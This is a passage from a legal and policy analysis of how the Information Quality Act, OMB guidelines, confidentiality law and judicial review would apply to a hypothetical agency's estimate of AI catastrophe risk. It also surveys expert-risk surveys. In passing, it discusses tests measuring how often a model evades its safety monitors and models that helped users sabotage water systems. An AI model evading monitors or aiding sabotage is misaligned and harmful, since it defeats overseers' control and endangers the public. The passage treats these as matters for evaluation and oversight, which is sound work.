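The team first audited a sample of the original records. It found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results. It then repeated the original calculations on the same data and found a difference in death rates of 28 percent instead of 26 for the Harvard study, and 18 percent instead of 17 for the Cancer Society study. The team could not audit the Cancer Society study's air quality data, so it built its own dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

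Next the team changed the assumptions. Most changes made little difference, but three weakened the link between fine particles and deaths:

- including sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, in the analysis of the Cancer Society data;
- allowing for the fact that nearby cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates;
- accounting for the general decline in particle levels during the Harvard study.

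The link held in all of these tests. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths, a more complicated finding than either original study had reported.

If the team had only repeated the original calculations, it would have reported a near-perfect match and missed the role of sulfur dioxide. An agency using confidential AI data should therefore let its reviewer try different assumptions as well as check the arithmetic.

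The precedent is less helpful here because Harvard and the Cancer Society volunteered their data and would not have had to pay for cleaner air, whereas an AI developer would have to pay for testing. The reanalysis also took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication, and in that time an AI developer would probably have replaced the model the agency was asking about.

### EPA's 2021 rule on underlying data

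The argument over secret data continued after the reanalysis. In January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, EPA issued a rule on studies that measure how the dose of a pollutant affects health. When such studies were pivotal to a significant regulation or to influential scientific information, EPA would give greater consideration to those whose underlying data were available for independent validation. EPA's administrator could grant exemptions.

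Supporters argued that people should not have to obey rules based on data that outsiders could not check. Opponents, including many scientific organizations, replied that EPA would discount good studies because the patients' medical records behind them were confidential.

The rule lasted less than a month. EPA had issued it under a federal "housekeeping" statute, which lets agencies manage their internal affairs, and had put it into effect immediately. The Environmental Defense Fund and two Montana groups sued. On January 27, Judge Brian Morris of the federal district court in Montana held that the rule was substantive, not procedural, so EPA could not skip the usual 30-day delay. That also undermined EPA's claim of authority, because the housekeeping statute does not authorize substantive rules. The new Biden administration asked him to vacate the rule, and he did on February 1.

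Morris did not decide whether an agency may give less weight to studies that use confidential data. An agency with proper authority could still adopt such a policy, and the argument for it is stronger for AI than for air pollution. Unlike a patient in a health study, an AI developer has a stake in the outcome of a regulation, and it can choose which test results to share.

Automatically discounting unpublished results could also backfire because of the same incentive. A developer whose model had performed alarmingly could weaken the case for regulation by refusing to publish. OMB's approach avoids this problem because the agency can give unfavorable unpublished results full weight once they pass the robustness checks.

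### Legal limits on release

An agency that published the developer's records anyway would probably break the law. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other confidential business information without legal authorization. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, and removal from the job. Outside reviewers might not be federal employees, so the agency should also bind them by contract.

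The public could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could withhold them under exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Unpublished tests of an unreleased AI model would easily qualify if the agency had made that promise.

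Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. But courts have interpreted the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as the exemption, so the agency usually can't release exempt material without the owner's consent or other legal authority. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential. The company can then ask a court to block the release.

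Exemption 4 covers information obtained from someone outside the federal government, and courts have generally not applied it to information that the government generates. If federal evaluators ran the 1,000 tests themselves, the agency would find it harder to withhold the 20 percent figure as a business secret, although it could still protect any confidential details about the model that the results revealed. It could also withhold properly classified results under a separate exemption.

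### How federal evaluators get access to models

As of late 2026, federal evaluators depended on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. It can test models before and after release, and developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be classified. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. By October, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* used a new name for the Center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for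 Super Intelligence.

NIST presented the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. It did not announce what evaluators may publish, or whether another agency may use their results to support a regulation. The hypothetical agency would have to settle both points with the Center and the developer before relying on any results. Developers might also share less if they expected their cooperation to lead to a rule that cost each of them $60 million a year.

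Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a classified process for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licenses or approval before release.

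In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for these models and decides which ones meet it. She recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Her proposal would also help the hypothetical agency, which needs a reviewer with both qualities.

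Secrecy about the standard itself would be a bigger obstacle. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the agency reported only that a model had crossed a classified threshold, it could not disclose the methods and assumptions behind that finding, so it would struggle to use the finding in an influential estimate even if every test had been sound.

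Developers may soon have more outside reports to offer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. An auditor's findings could be useful evidence, but an auditor paid by a developer would have a conflict of interest and should not also review the agency's report.

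### A procedure for the hypothetical report

The agency should negotiate a written agreement before it accepts the developer's data. The Health Effects Institute's agreement is a good model for secure storage and limits on sharing, but two terms would need to change.

Krewski's team agreed to return or dispose of the original data when the project ended. Federal records law, however, restricts what the hypothetical agency can destroy, and someone may challenge the estimate years later. The developer should therefore agree to preserve the complete records for as long as the rule is open to challenge.

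The developer should also have no right to approve the reviewer's conclusions. It could have two weeks to point out trade secrets in the draft, and the agency would then make the final decision within the limits of the law. This would avoid the weakness that METR acknowledged in its own arrangement.

The agency would then appoint a *cleared reviewer*, meaning someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement and, if any material is classified, holds a security clearance. The reviewer would work on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment, which the Office of Management and Budget described in 2019 as a common way to give researchers access to the most sensitive data. The material could be divided like this:

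| Material | What the public sees | What the cleared reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer, the model version and the test dates | Checks them against the original records |
| Scoring | The rule, and the number of runs with each outcome | Rescores a random sample of 100 runs |
| Estimate | The formula, and the results under all three scoring rules | Recalculates them and tries other assumptions |
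| Test questions | A general description | Reads them and judges whether they measure evasion |
| Full records of each run | Nothing | Reads a sample, and checks that no runs are missing |
| The model | Nothing beyond its name and version | Runs 100 new tests without seeing its code or numerical weights |

The agency would need the developer's consent to publish the number of runs with each outcome, because those numbers could themselves be confidential business information. If the developer refused, the agency could publish only the range of final estimates, from 3.5 to 5.25 percent, with a description of the checks. That would be much less informative, and the developer could still object that readers could calculate the evasion rates from the estimates.

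The new tests would show whether the original result was a fluke. If the true evasion rate were 20 percent, 100 independent runs would usually produce between 12 and 28 evasions. Forty-five evasions would suggest that the developer had used easier monitoring conditions or a different version of the model, or had left out some unfavorable runs. The reviewer should also ask for a list of every test the developer ran on the model, because reanalyzing the 1,000 shared runs could not reveal another 1,000 that the developer withheld.

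The agency has good reasons to withhold the test questions and the detailed records. Developers could train future models on published questions, which would make the test useless. A detailed description of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone misuse the model. But the agency should publish the reviewer's name, the instructions it gave the reviewer, and the reviewer's findings, including any check the developer did not allow.

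Confidential results could also enter the report through the ten experts. If the agency briefs them on the developer's tests, their estimates will partly reflect data that readers can't see. The agency should ask for estimates before and after the briefing and publish both sets. If the median rose from 2 to 3.5 percent, readers would know how much the confidential evidence changed the estimate.

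## Correction requests and lawsuits

An AI company that objects to the hypothetical agency's 3.5 percent estimate can ask the agency to correct it. If the agency refuses, a court is unlikely to overrule the agency, because judges have declined to enforce the IQA. The company has a better chance once the agency adopts its testing rule, when it can challenge the rule in court and dispute the estimate as part of that case.

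### Filing a request and appealing a refusal

The Act lets "affected persons" seek corrections but does not define the term. According to GAO (2015), OMB counts groups, organizations and corporations as persons, and told agencies to consult the public about who is affected. The requesters listed in EPA's *Request for Correction and Reconsideration* include chemical companies, environmental groups, private citizens, and four US senators who objected to a proposed rule on water pollution permits. An AI developer facing testing costs of $60 million a year would plainly be affected. A safety group that considered the 3.5 percent estimate too low could probably file too.

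Agencies typically ask anyone requesting a correction to identify the exact passage, name the quality standard it violates and propose a correction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lets agencies reject requests that offer no justification. In its 2023 answers to agencies, OMB listed errors in data and misuse of statistical techniques among the valid grounds for a request.

The 2019 memorandum set the 120-day limit because agencies had often extended their deadlines and taken a year or more to respond. An agency can now exceed the limit only if the requester agrees. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also told agencies to answer each argument about data quality, to avoid discussing policy, and to share draft responses with it before sending them. OIRA, which is part of OMB, could therefore see the draft response to a complaint about a number in the hypothetical report while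 reviewing a rule that used that number.

If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal by filing a *request for reconsideration*. The people who decide the appeal must not have worked on the first response, and they should understand the type of evidence in dispute and be senior enough to disagree with the colleagues who wrote it. The staff who produced the original report may still present their views, so the company can expect the agency's elicitation specialists to defend their work at both stages.

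The old delays sometimes lasted years. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, asked EPA in fiscal year 2018 to correct its information on ethylene oxide. According to EPA's list, it issued a response in December 2019, a further signed response in December 2021, and its answer to the appeal in July 2022.

The new deadline did not fix this immediately. In its *CEI Letter to OMB* (2020), the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, complained that two agencies were not complying with the memorandum in handling its requests, and petitioned OMB for a rule on enforcement. EPA answered one of the think tank's requests, on greenhouse gases, in January 2022, at least 29 months after receiving it.

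### How often requests succeed

Agencies received more than 24,000 correction requests in fiscal year 2003, but nearly all concerned flood insurance maps and other routine matters. Three agencies then stopped classifying such requests under the Act, and the total fell to 62 the next year. Over the two years, the Government Accountability Office (2006) counted 80 requests about scientific or other complex information. More than half came from businesses, trade groups and other profit-oriented organizations. Requesters appealed 39 decisions, and eight appeals led to changes.

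GAO's 2015 review covered fiscal years 2010 to 2014. In that period 16 agencies reported 87 requests on their websites:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| No correction | 59 |
| Partial correction | 15 |
| Full correction | 11 |
| Still pending | 2 |

About 30 percent of requesters received a full or partial correction, but in partial corrections the agency usually clarified its wording without changing the underlying data. None of the 19 appeals had produced a correction by November 2015, although two were still undecided.

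One successful request came in December 2010, when a private citizen told the Patent and Trademark Office that its online database had labeled some patent images with the wrong number. The office rescanned the correct patent and replaced the images within two weeks.

By contrast, a dispute over lead poisoning led to no changes. In June 2010 a trade association challenged the data behind public service advertisements on protecting children from lead, and asked EPA and the housing department to withdraw their sponsorship. The two agencies replied 18 months later that they had thoroughly reviewed the information.

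These figures suggest that an AI company would be more likely to win a correction by showing that an expert was misquoted than by disputing the experts' judgment. They don't show whether agencies refuse good requests, because GAO did not judge the requests' merits.

OMB's data for 2003 to 2023 cover hundreds of correction requests, many of them to large regulatory agencies. According to its *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository*, OMB recorded each outcome after any appeal, so a request that succeeded only on appeal counts as a success. When old records stated only that an agency had denied an appeal, OMB assumed that the agency had made no correction, which affected about ten requests. OMB also warns that its totals for 2003 and 2004 are too high because they include some requests unrelated to the Act.

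OMB found that professional societies filed no correction requests from fiscal year 2019 to 2023. They apparently take their objections elsewhere, perhaps to journals or public comment periods.

Officials have explained the low numbers in different ways. EPA staff told GAO that the agency's information had improved because the public could comment before publication. A former head of OIRA thought the Act had lost most of its momentum when courts ruled that they could not review agencies' decisions. Both explanations are plausible, and a company might reasonably decide that a request isn't worth a lawyer's time if a court can't review the agency's decision.

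### A request against the hypothetical report

Suppose the hypothetical agency publishes its report a few months before it proposes the rule, and an AI company files a correction request with four complaints.

| Complaint | The agency's best answer |
|---|---|
| The agency recorded one expert's answer as 5 percent when she said 0.5 | Check the original record, correct the answer and recalculate |
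| The 30 people who declined to take part would have given lower answers | Refer to the peer reviewers' findings on this point |
| The company's own panel of ten experts gave a median of 0.2 percent | Compare the methods, and consider the results when it next revises the report |
| The risk is too speculative to justify testing | Decline to answer, because this is a policy argument |

The misrecorded answer is the company's strongest complaint. Correcting it would lower the median from 3.5 to 1.5 percent and the rule's estimated benefits from $470 million to $200 million a year. OMB requires corrected information to meet the same standards as new information, so the agency would have to revise the benefit estimates as well as the median. It should also send the revised analysis back to peer reviewers, since the change is large enough to affect the case for the rule.

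The agency can answer the complaint about the missing 30 people briefly if its peer reviewers examined the same issue, because OMB lets agencies refer to an earlier review. This works only if the reviewers were satisfied, because the company would quote them if they wrote that the low response rate made the median unreliable.

The rival panel is harder to answer. The Office of Management and Budget gives agencies discretion over evidence that appears after publication, and notes that a single new study may not require an immediate update to a literature review. The agency also doesn't have to repeat the study to confirm its estimate. But it plans to base a rule on that estimate, so waiting until the next revision to consider the rival panel could look evasive. The agency should at least explain whether the two panels defined catastrophe the same way and how the company chose its experts.

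If the company waits to file its request until the rule is open for public comment, the agency can treat the request as a comment and answer it when it issues the final rule. Agencies did this with 10 of the 16 requests related to rules in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. GAO noted that a request filed before the formal process begins could affect whether and when an agency starts writing a rule.

EPA posts letters from third parties about pending correction requests. At an agency with the same practice, a safety group could defend the 3.5 percent figure or argue for the mean. The company may benefit even if the agency refuses its request, because a point-by-point answer shows how the agency would defend the estimate in court.

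### Three obstacles to suing over a refusal

The IQA does not mention courts. To have a judge overturn an agency's refusal to correct information, a company would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute people use to challenge agency decisions. The company would have to show that it has standing, that the refusal is a final agency action, and that the law gives judges a standard to apply. Courts and commentators often merge these requirements by saying the IQA is "not reviewable," but a company could meet one and fail another.

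#### Standing

*Standing* requires that the person suing has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The leading IQA case on standing is *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006).

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had advised Americans to eat less salt, citing a clinical trial it had funded. The Salt Institute, a trade association, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested the trial's data for particular groups of participants. They argued that outsiders could not reproduce the government's claims without the data. The health agency denied the request and the appeal.

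The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, held that the plaintiffs had no standing. They claimed that the government had deprived them of information and of correct information, but the court found that the IQA gives nobody a legal right to either, because it only orders OMB to write guidelines. Without such a right, the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of injury that lets a federal court hear a case.

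An AI company might be able to distinguish its case by proving a financial loss. If its insurer canceled a policy and cited the 3.5 percent estimate, the company would have a more ordinary injury than a lack of information.

In *Tozzi v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2001), Jim Tozzi, who largely wrote the Act, and others challenged the department's decision to list dioxin as a known human carcinogen. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that one plaintiff had standing because the listing threatened its sales. That plaintiff made medical devices containing PVC, a plastic that can release dioxin when hospitals burn it. The court upheld the listing, and the case did not depend on the IQA, but it shows that lost business can give a company standing to challenge government information.

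#### Final agency action

Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. Refusing a correction request on appeal normally completes the process. Legal consequences are much harder to show, because a report on AI risk does not order anyone to do anything.

In 2004, the trial court in the salt case had ruled against the plaintiffs on this ground too. It followed *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), in which the tobacco industry challenged EPA's report classifying secondhand smoke as a carcinogen. The Fourth Circuit held that the report was not final agency action because it imposed no legal duties, even though it had led many people to restrict smoking.

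The dioxin listing was different because other regulations imposed duties once a substance was on the list. The hypothetical report would resemble the smoking report if the agency only published it, but it would be more like the dioxin listing if another regulation required, for example, extra insurance from any industry with an official catastrophe risk above 1 percent.

#### A standard for judges to apply

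The APA also bars review of decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. The Supreme Court explained in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that this exception applies when a statute gives judges no meaningful standard for assessing the agency's choice. The trial court in the salt case thought neither the IQA nor OMB's guidelines provided such a standard.

OMB's explanation of its guidelines partly supports that conclusion. The guidelines define objectivity and reproducibility in some detail, but OMB requires agencies "to undertake only the degree of correction that they conclude is appropriate." A judge could easily decide whether an agency had misrecorded an expert's answer, but would find it harder to decide whether the agency had to fix the error now, in next year's edition or not at all.

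### Cases that courts decided on narrower grounds

Two appeals courts rejected IQA claims because OMB had excluded the information at issue from its definition of dissemination, so the courts did not need to decide whether the Act creates enforceable rights.

In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), a maker of small cigars argued that the Agriculture Department had miscalculated the company's share under a program that charged tobacco companies to fund payments to tobacco growers. The company used the IQA to seek disclosure and correction of the figures. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had produced the figures in an adjudication, because it was determining a particular company's liability, and OMB's guidelines exclude adjudications. The court deferred to that exclusion because Congress had authorized OMB to write "binding guidelines" under the Act.

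In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the Justice Department's refusal to correct press releases about a criminal conviction. A jury had convicted Scott Harkonen, a former drug company executive, of wire fraud over a press release about a clinical trial, and he asked the department to correct how its own releases described what he had done. The department refused because OMB's guidelines and its own exclude press releases. The court found that Congress had not defined "dissemination" and that OMB's exclusion was a reasonable reading of the Act.

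The D.C. Circuit took a broader approach in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015). States, companies and environmental groups challenged EPA's decisions about which areas met a federal ozone standard, and one of the many arguments was that EPA had violated the IQA. The court rejected it and observed that almost every court to consider such a claim had found that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties."

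That statement counts against any future plaintiff, although it mainly reports what other judges had decided. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Information Quality Assurance Act* (2024) still cited the case as current law in December 2024. The committee was explaining a predecessor of H.R. 6329, and had amended that earlier bill to clarify that it would create no new right to judicial review.

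### The argument that courts could enforce the Act

Supporters of judicial review point out that Congress told OMB to require procedures through which affected persons can "seek and obtain" correction. They argue that the word "obtain" would add very little if agencies could refuse every valid request. They also argue that a plaintiff doesn't need the IQA to create a right to sue, because the APA already provides one for people an agency's action has injured.

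They can also point to the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the exception for agency discretion. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), the Court allowed review of a decision not to exclude land from a protected habitat, even though the statute provides only that the agency "may" exclude land after weighing the costs and benefits. OMB's definition of reproducibility is arguably at least as specific a standard for judges to apply. And if the guidelines are "binding," as the D.C. Circuit called them in the tobacco case, a court could check whether an agency had followed them.

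The main reply is that Congress addressed its instructions on correction to OMB. It told OMB what the guidelines must contain, and OMB chose to leave the degree of correction to agencies. The D.C. Circuit also used the word "binding" when discussing whether to defer to OMB's definitions, so it is weak evidence that outsiders can enforce the guidelines. Even under a broad view of reviewability, a challenge still requires final agency action. The government can accept that a judge can spot a misquoted expert and still argue that the misquotation has no legal consequences.

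The argument for judicial review is therefore strongest when a clear factual error causes a measurable loss and triggers a legal duty, and it is weak for a stand-alone report. Bakst (2020) blames the Act's disappointing record partly on a lack of agency accountability, but only Congress could reliably make agencies accountable through the courts.

### The end of Chevron deference

The tobacco and press release cases both depended on deference to OMB. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

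The Court said that decisions upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents, and that reliance on *Chevron* alone is not enough reason to overrule them. An AI company in California that challenged a press release would still have to contend with *Harkonen*.

In a part of the country without such a precedent, the company could argue that a press release disseminates information, as it does in ordinary English. The government would answer that Congress ordered OMB to write the guidelines and so gave it discretion over the details. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can delegate such discretion, and judges then decide the limits of the delegation and whether the agency acted reasonably within them. But section 515 does not expressly direct OMB to define dissemination, so the outcome is uncertain.

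OMB's consistency would help the government, because under *Loper Bright* judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has maintained ever since. OMB excluded press releases and adjudications in its original guidelines and repeated both exclusions in 2019.

If the company won on this point, the Act would cover the press release, but the company would still need standing and a final agency action. The ruling in the salt case still stands after the end of *Chevron* because the judges based it on their own reading of the Act.

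Another 2024 decision, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, could make it easier to challenge OMB's exclusions directly. The Supreme Court held that the six-year limit on APA suits starts when the plaintiff is injured, not when the agency issues the rule. A young AI company could therefore try to sue over guidelines from 2002, though it would face the same obstacles.

### Challenging the rule instead

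Once the hypothetical agency issues its testing rule, most of these obstacles no longer apply. The rule is final, imposes legal duties, and costs each developer $60 million a year. The company can ask a court to set the rule aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the APA.

The Supreme Court described the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after regulators dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. A rule is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The Court found that the regulators had not adequately explained why they did not simply require airbags.

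#### Using information quality failures as evidence

The facts that show a violation of OMB's guidelines can also prove a violation of the APA, although violating the guidelines does not by itself make a rule arbitrary. If the agency had ignored the misrecorded answer, the company could have argued that the agency justified a rule with a number it knew to be wrong, without having to argue that the IQA required a correction.

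The administrative record would contain the peer reviewers' report, the agency's response and its certification that it had complied with OMB's standards. If the reviewers had called the panel unrepresentative and the agency had never answered them, the company could use these documents to show that the agency had overlooked an important problem. Courts normally consider only the record and objections raised during the comment period, so the company should also submit its correction request as a comment.

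The D.C. Circuit interprets the APA as requiring agencies to disclose the factual basis of a proposed rule, so failing to disclose it can be a separate ground for overturning the rule. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), truck regulators had allowed longer driving hours after changing how their model estimated crash risk. The court struck down parts of the rule because the public had not had a chance to comment on the new method. An agency that waited until the final rule to disclose how it had combined its experts' answers would risk the same result.

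The company could not be sure every court would agree. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs notes that the APA does not expressly state the disclosure requirement, that the Supreme Court has never formally recognized it, and that some judges have questioned it. The committee also reports that agencies' failure to explain and document their work is one of the most common reasons they lose in court.

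#### When a weak estimate can sink a rule

Courts can overturn a rule when an agency estimates its effects selectively. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit overturned a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The court found that the Commission had framed the rule's costs and benefits inconsistently and had too little evidence for its claim that the rule would improve boards' performance.

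The hypothetical agency could make a similar mistake by calling the 3.5 percent median its best estimate but using the 10 percent mean to calculate the rule's benefits. The rule would then appear to pass a cost-benefit test that it fails with the median. The agency could defend the mean as the right input for an expected value, but it would need to give that reason in the rule itself, because judges generally don't accept explanations that an agency's lawyers devise later.

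An agency can also lose in court by not responding when its assumptions change. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked a plan to reduce air pollution drifting between states. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, and commenters asked whether the same requirements would make sense if some states dropped out. The Court thought EPA had probably failed to give a reasonable answer. If one of the ten experts withdrew her estimate during the comment period, the hypothetical agency should explain whether the other nine estimates still justified the rule.

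The wording of the statute behind the rule can matter more than the quality of the estimate. In the right whale case that the 2025 executive order cites, the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that the law required fisheries officials to assess what was likely, so they could not resolve uncertainty by assuming the worst for the whales. If the statute behind the testing rule covered only "likely" harms, a 3.5 percent chance of catastrophe would be hard to fit within it, however carefully the agency had questioned its experts. That estimate would fit much more easily under a statute that covered "unreasonable risks."

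#### Why judges might uphold the rule

The company could not win merely by showing that the estimate was uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), nuclear regulators had assumed for licensing purposes that permanently stored waste would release no radiation into the environment, although nobody had built a permanent repository. The Supreme Court upheld their decision, writing that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

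Agencies also don't have to wait for better data. The FCC loosened limits on media ownership with little evidence about the effect on women and minority owners, after asking for more data and receiving almost none. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) because the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies. The hypothetical agency could cite this ruling if critics demanded a hundred experts instead of ten, provided it described the limits of its evidence honestly.

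*Loper Bright* doesn't change this kind of deference. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that judges interpret statutes independently but still defer to an agency's exercise of discretion under them. In the AI company's lawsuit, a court would therefore decide for itself whether the statute permits a testing rule at all, but would defer to the agency on whether 3.5 percent is the best estimate.

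Industry challenged EPA's toxicity value for ethylene oxide through both a correction request and a lawsuit. While the American Chemistry Council's request was pending, EPA used the value in a 2020 rule on chemical plants, and companies sued. In *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit examined the scientific objections in detail and found that EPA had reasonably defended its model and its refusal to adopt Texas regulators' much lower estimate of the danger. The companies lost, but a correction request alone would probably never have led judges to review the science.

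If the hypothetical agency lost, the court could cancel the rule or leave it in force while the agency repaired its explanation. The rule would be more likely to survive if the agency also gave a separate justification, such as the tests in which released models helped users sabotage water systems. A court can uphold a rule on one ground after rejecting another, but only if it is clear that the agency would have adopted the rule on the remaining ground alone. If that is true, the agency should say so in the rule.

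## Testing published estimates of AI catastrophe against the standards

A judge might ask why the hypothetical agency relied on ten experts when other organizations have questioned hundreds or thousands. The agency could adopt one of those published estimates instead, but it would then be vouching for the figure, so it would have to hold the research behind it to the same standards as its own work.

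### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. About 15 percent of those it contacted, or 2,778 people, took part.

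AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer in 2023 was 5 percent. AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents one of two variants. One added a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5 percent. The other covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent, even though a catastrophe from one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause.

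AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a 10 percent response rate. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the main question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1 and 25 percent.

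The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 percent to 10 percent even when few of them have changed their minds. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent. If two dozen of that majority had said 5 percent instead, the combined median would have been below 10 percent.

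An agency would also have to explain why AI Impacts removed 472 responses, or 23 percent of the total. AI Impacts may have had good reasons, but it had criticized a rival survey for apparently excluding 20 percent of completed answers.

Nonresponse is a more serious problem. About 760 people gave at least 10 percent in 2024, roughly 4 percent of everyone invited. AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that people already worried about AI produced the result. In 2023 the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. But that doesn't show what nonrespondents think. Portfolio adds AI Impacts' caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

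The survey's definition of catastrophe may be the hardest problem for the agency. Respondents could count a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control of their affairs, whereas the agency's report covers only extinction or at least 10 million deaths. The answers don't show how much of the 10 percent refers to deaths. The main question also has no time limit, while the agency's estimate ends in 2100.

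### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Some were specialists in AI or other hazards, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. Over several months they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the Institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

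Participants in the tournament estimated the probability of two AI outcomes by 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would remain. The 30 AI experts gave a median of 12 percent for catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction. The 88 superforecasters gave medians of 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent.

The gap extended beyond AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a researcher on the tournament, says that experts from all the subjects combined put the risk of extinction from any cause at 6 percent, while superforecasters put it at 1 percent. Debate did little to narrow the gap. A later project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results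 from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a median of 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics.

Since 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same group repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a catastrophe question with the tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity.

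The panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes AI as only a capable assistant under slow progress, and as able to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work under rapid progress. With slow progress up to 2030, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent. The Institute summarizes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

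The hypothetical agency needs one probability for its benefit calculation, so it would have to decide how likely each scenario is. The panelists, however, predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The Institute first reported their answers in 2025 as the average expert's probabilities, 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. It revised its report after a reader pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist who was sure that only 23 percent of her colleagues would choose "rapid" might consider rapid progress very unlikely herself.

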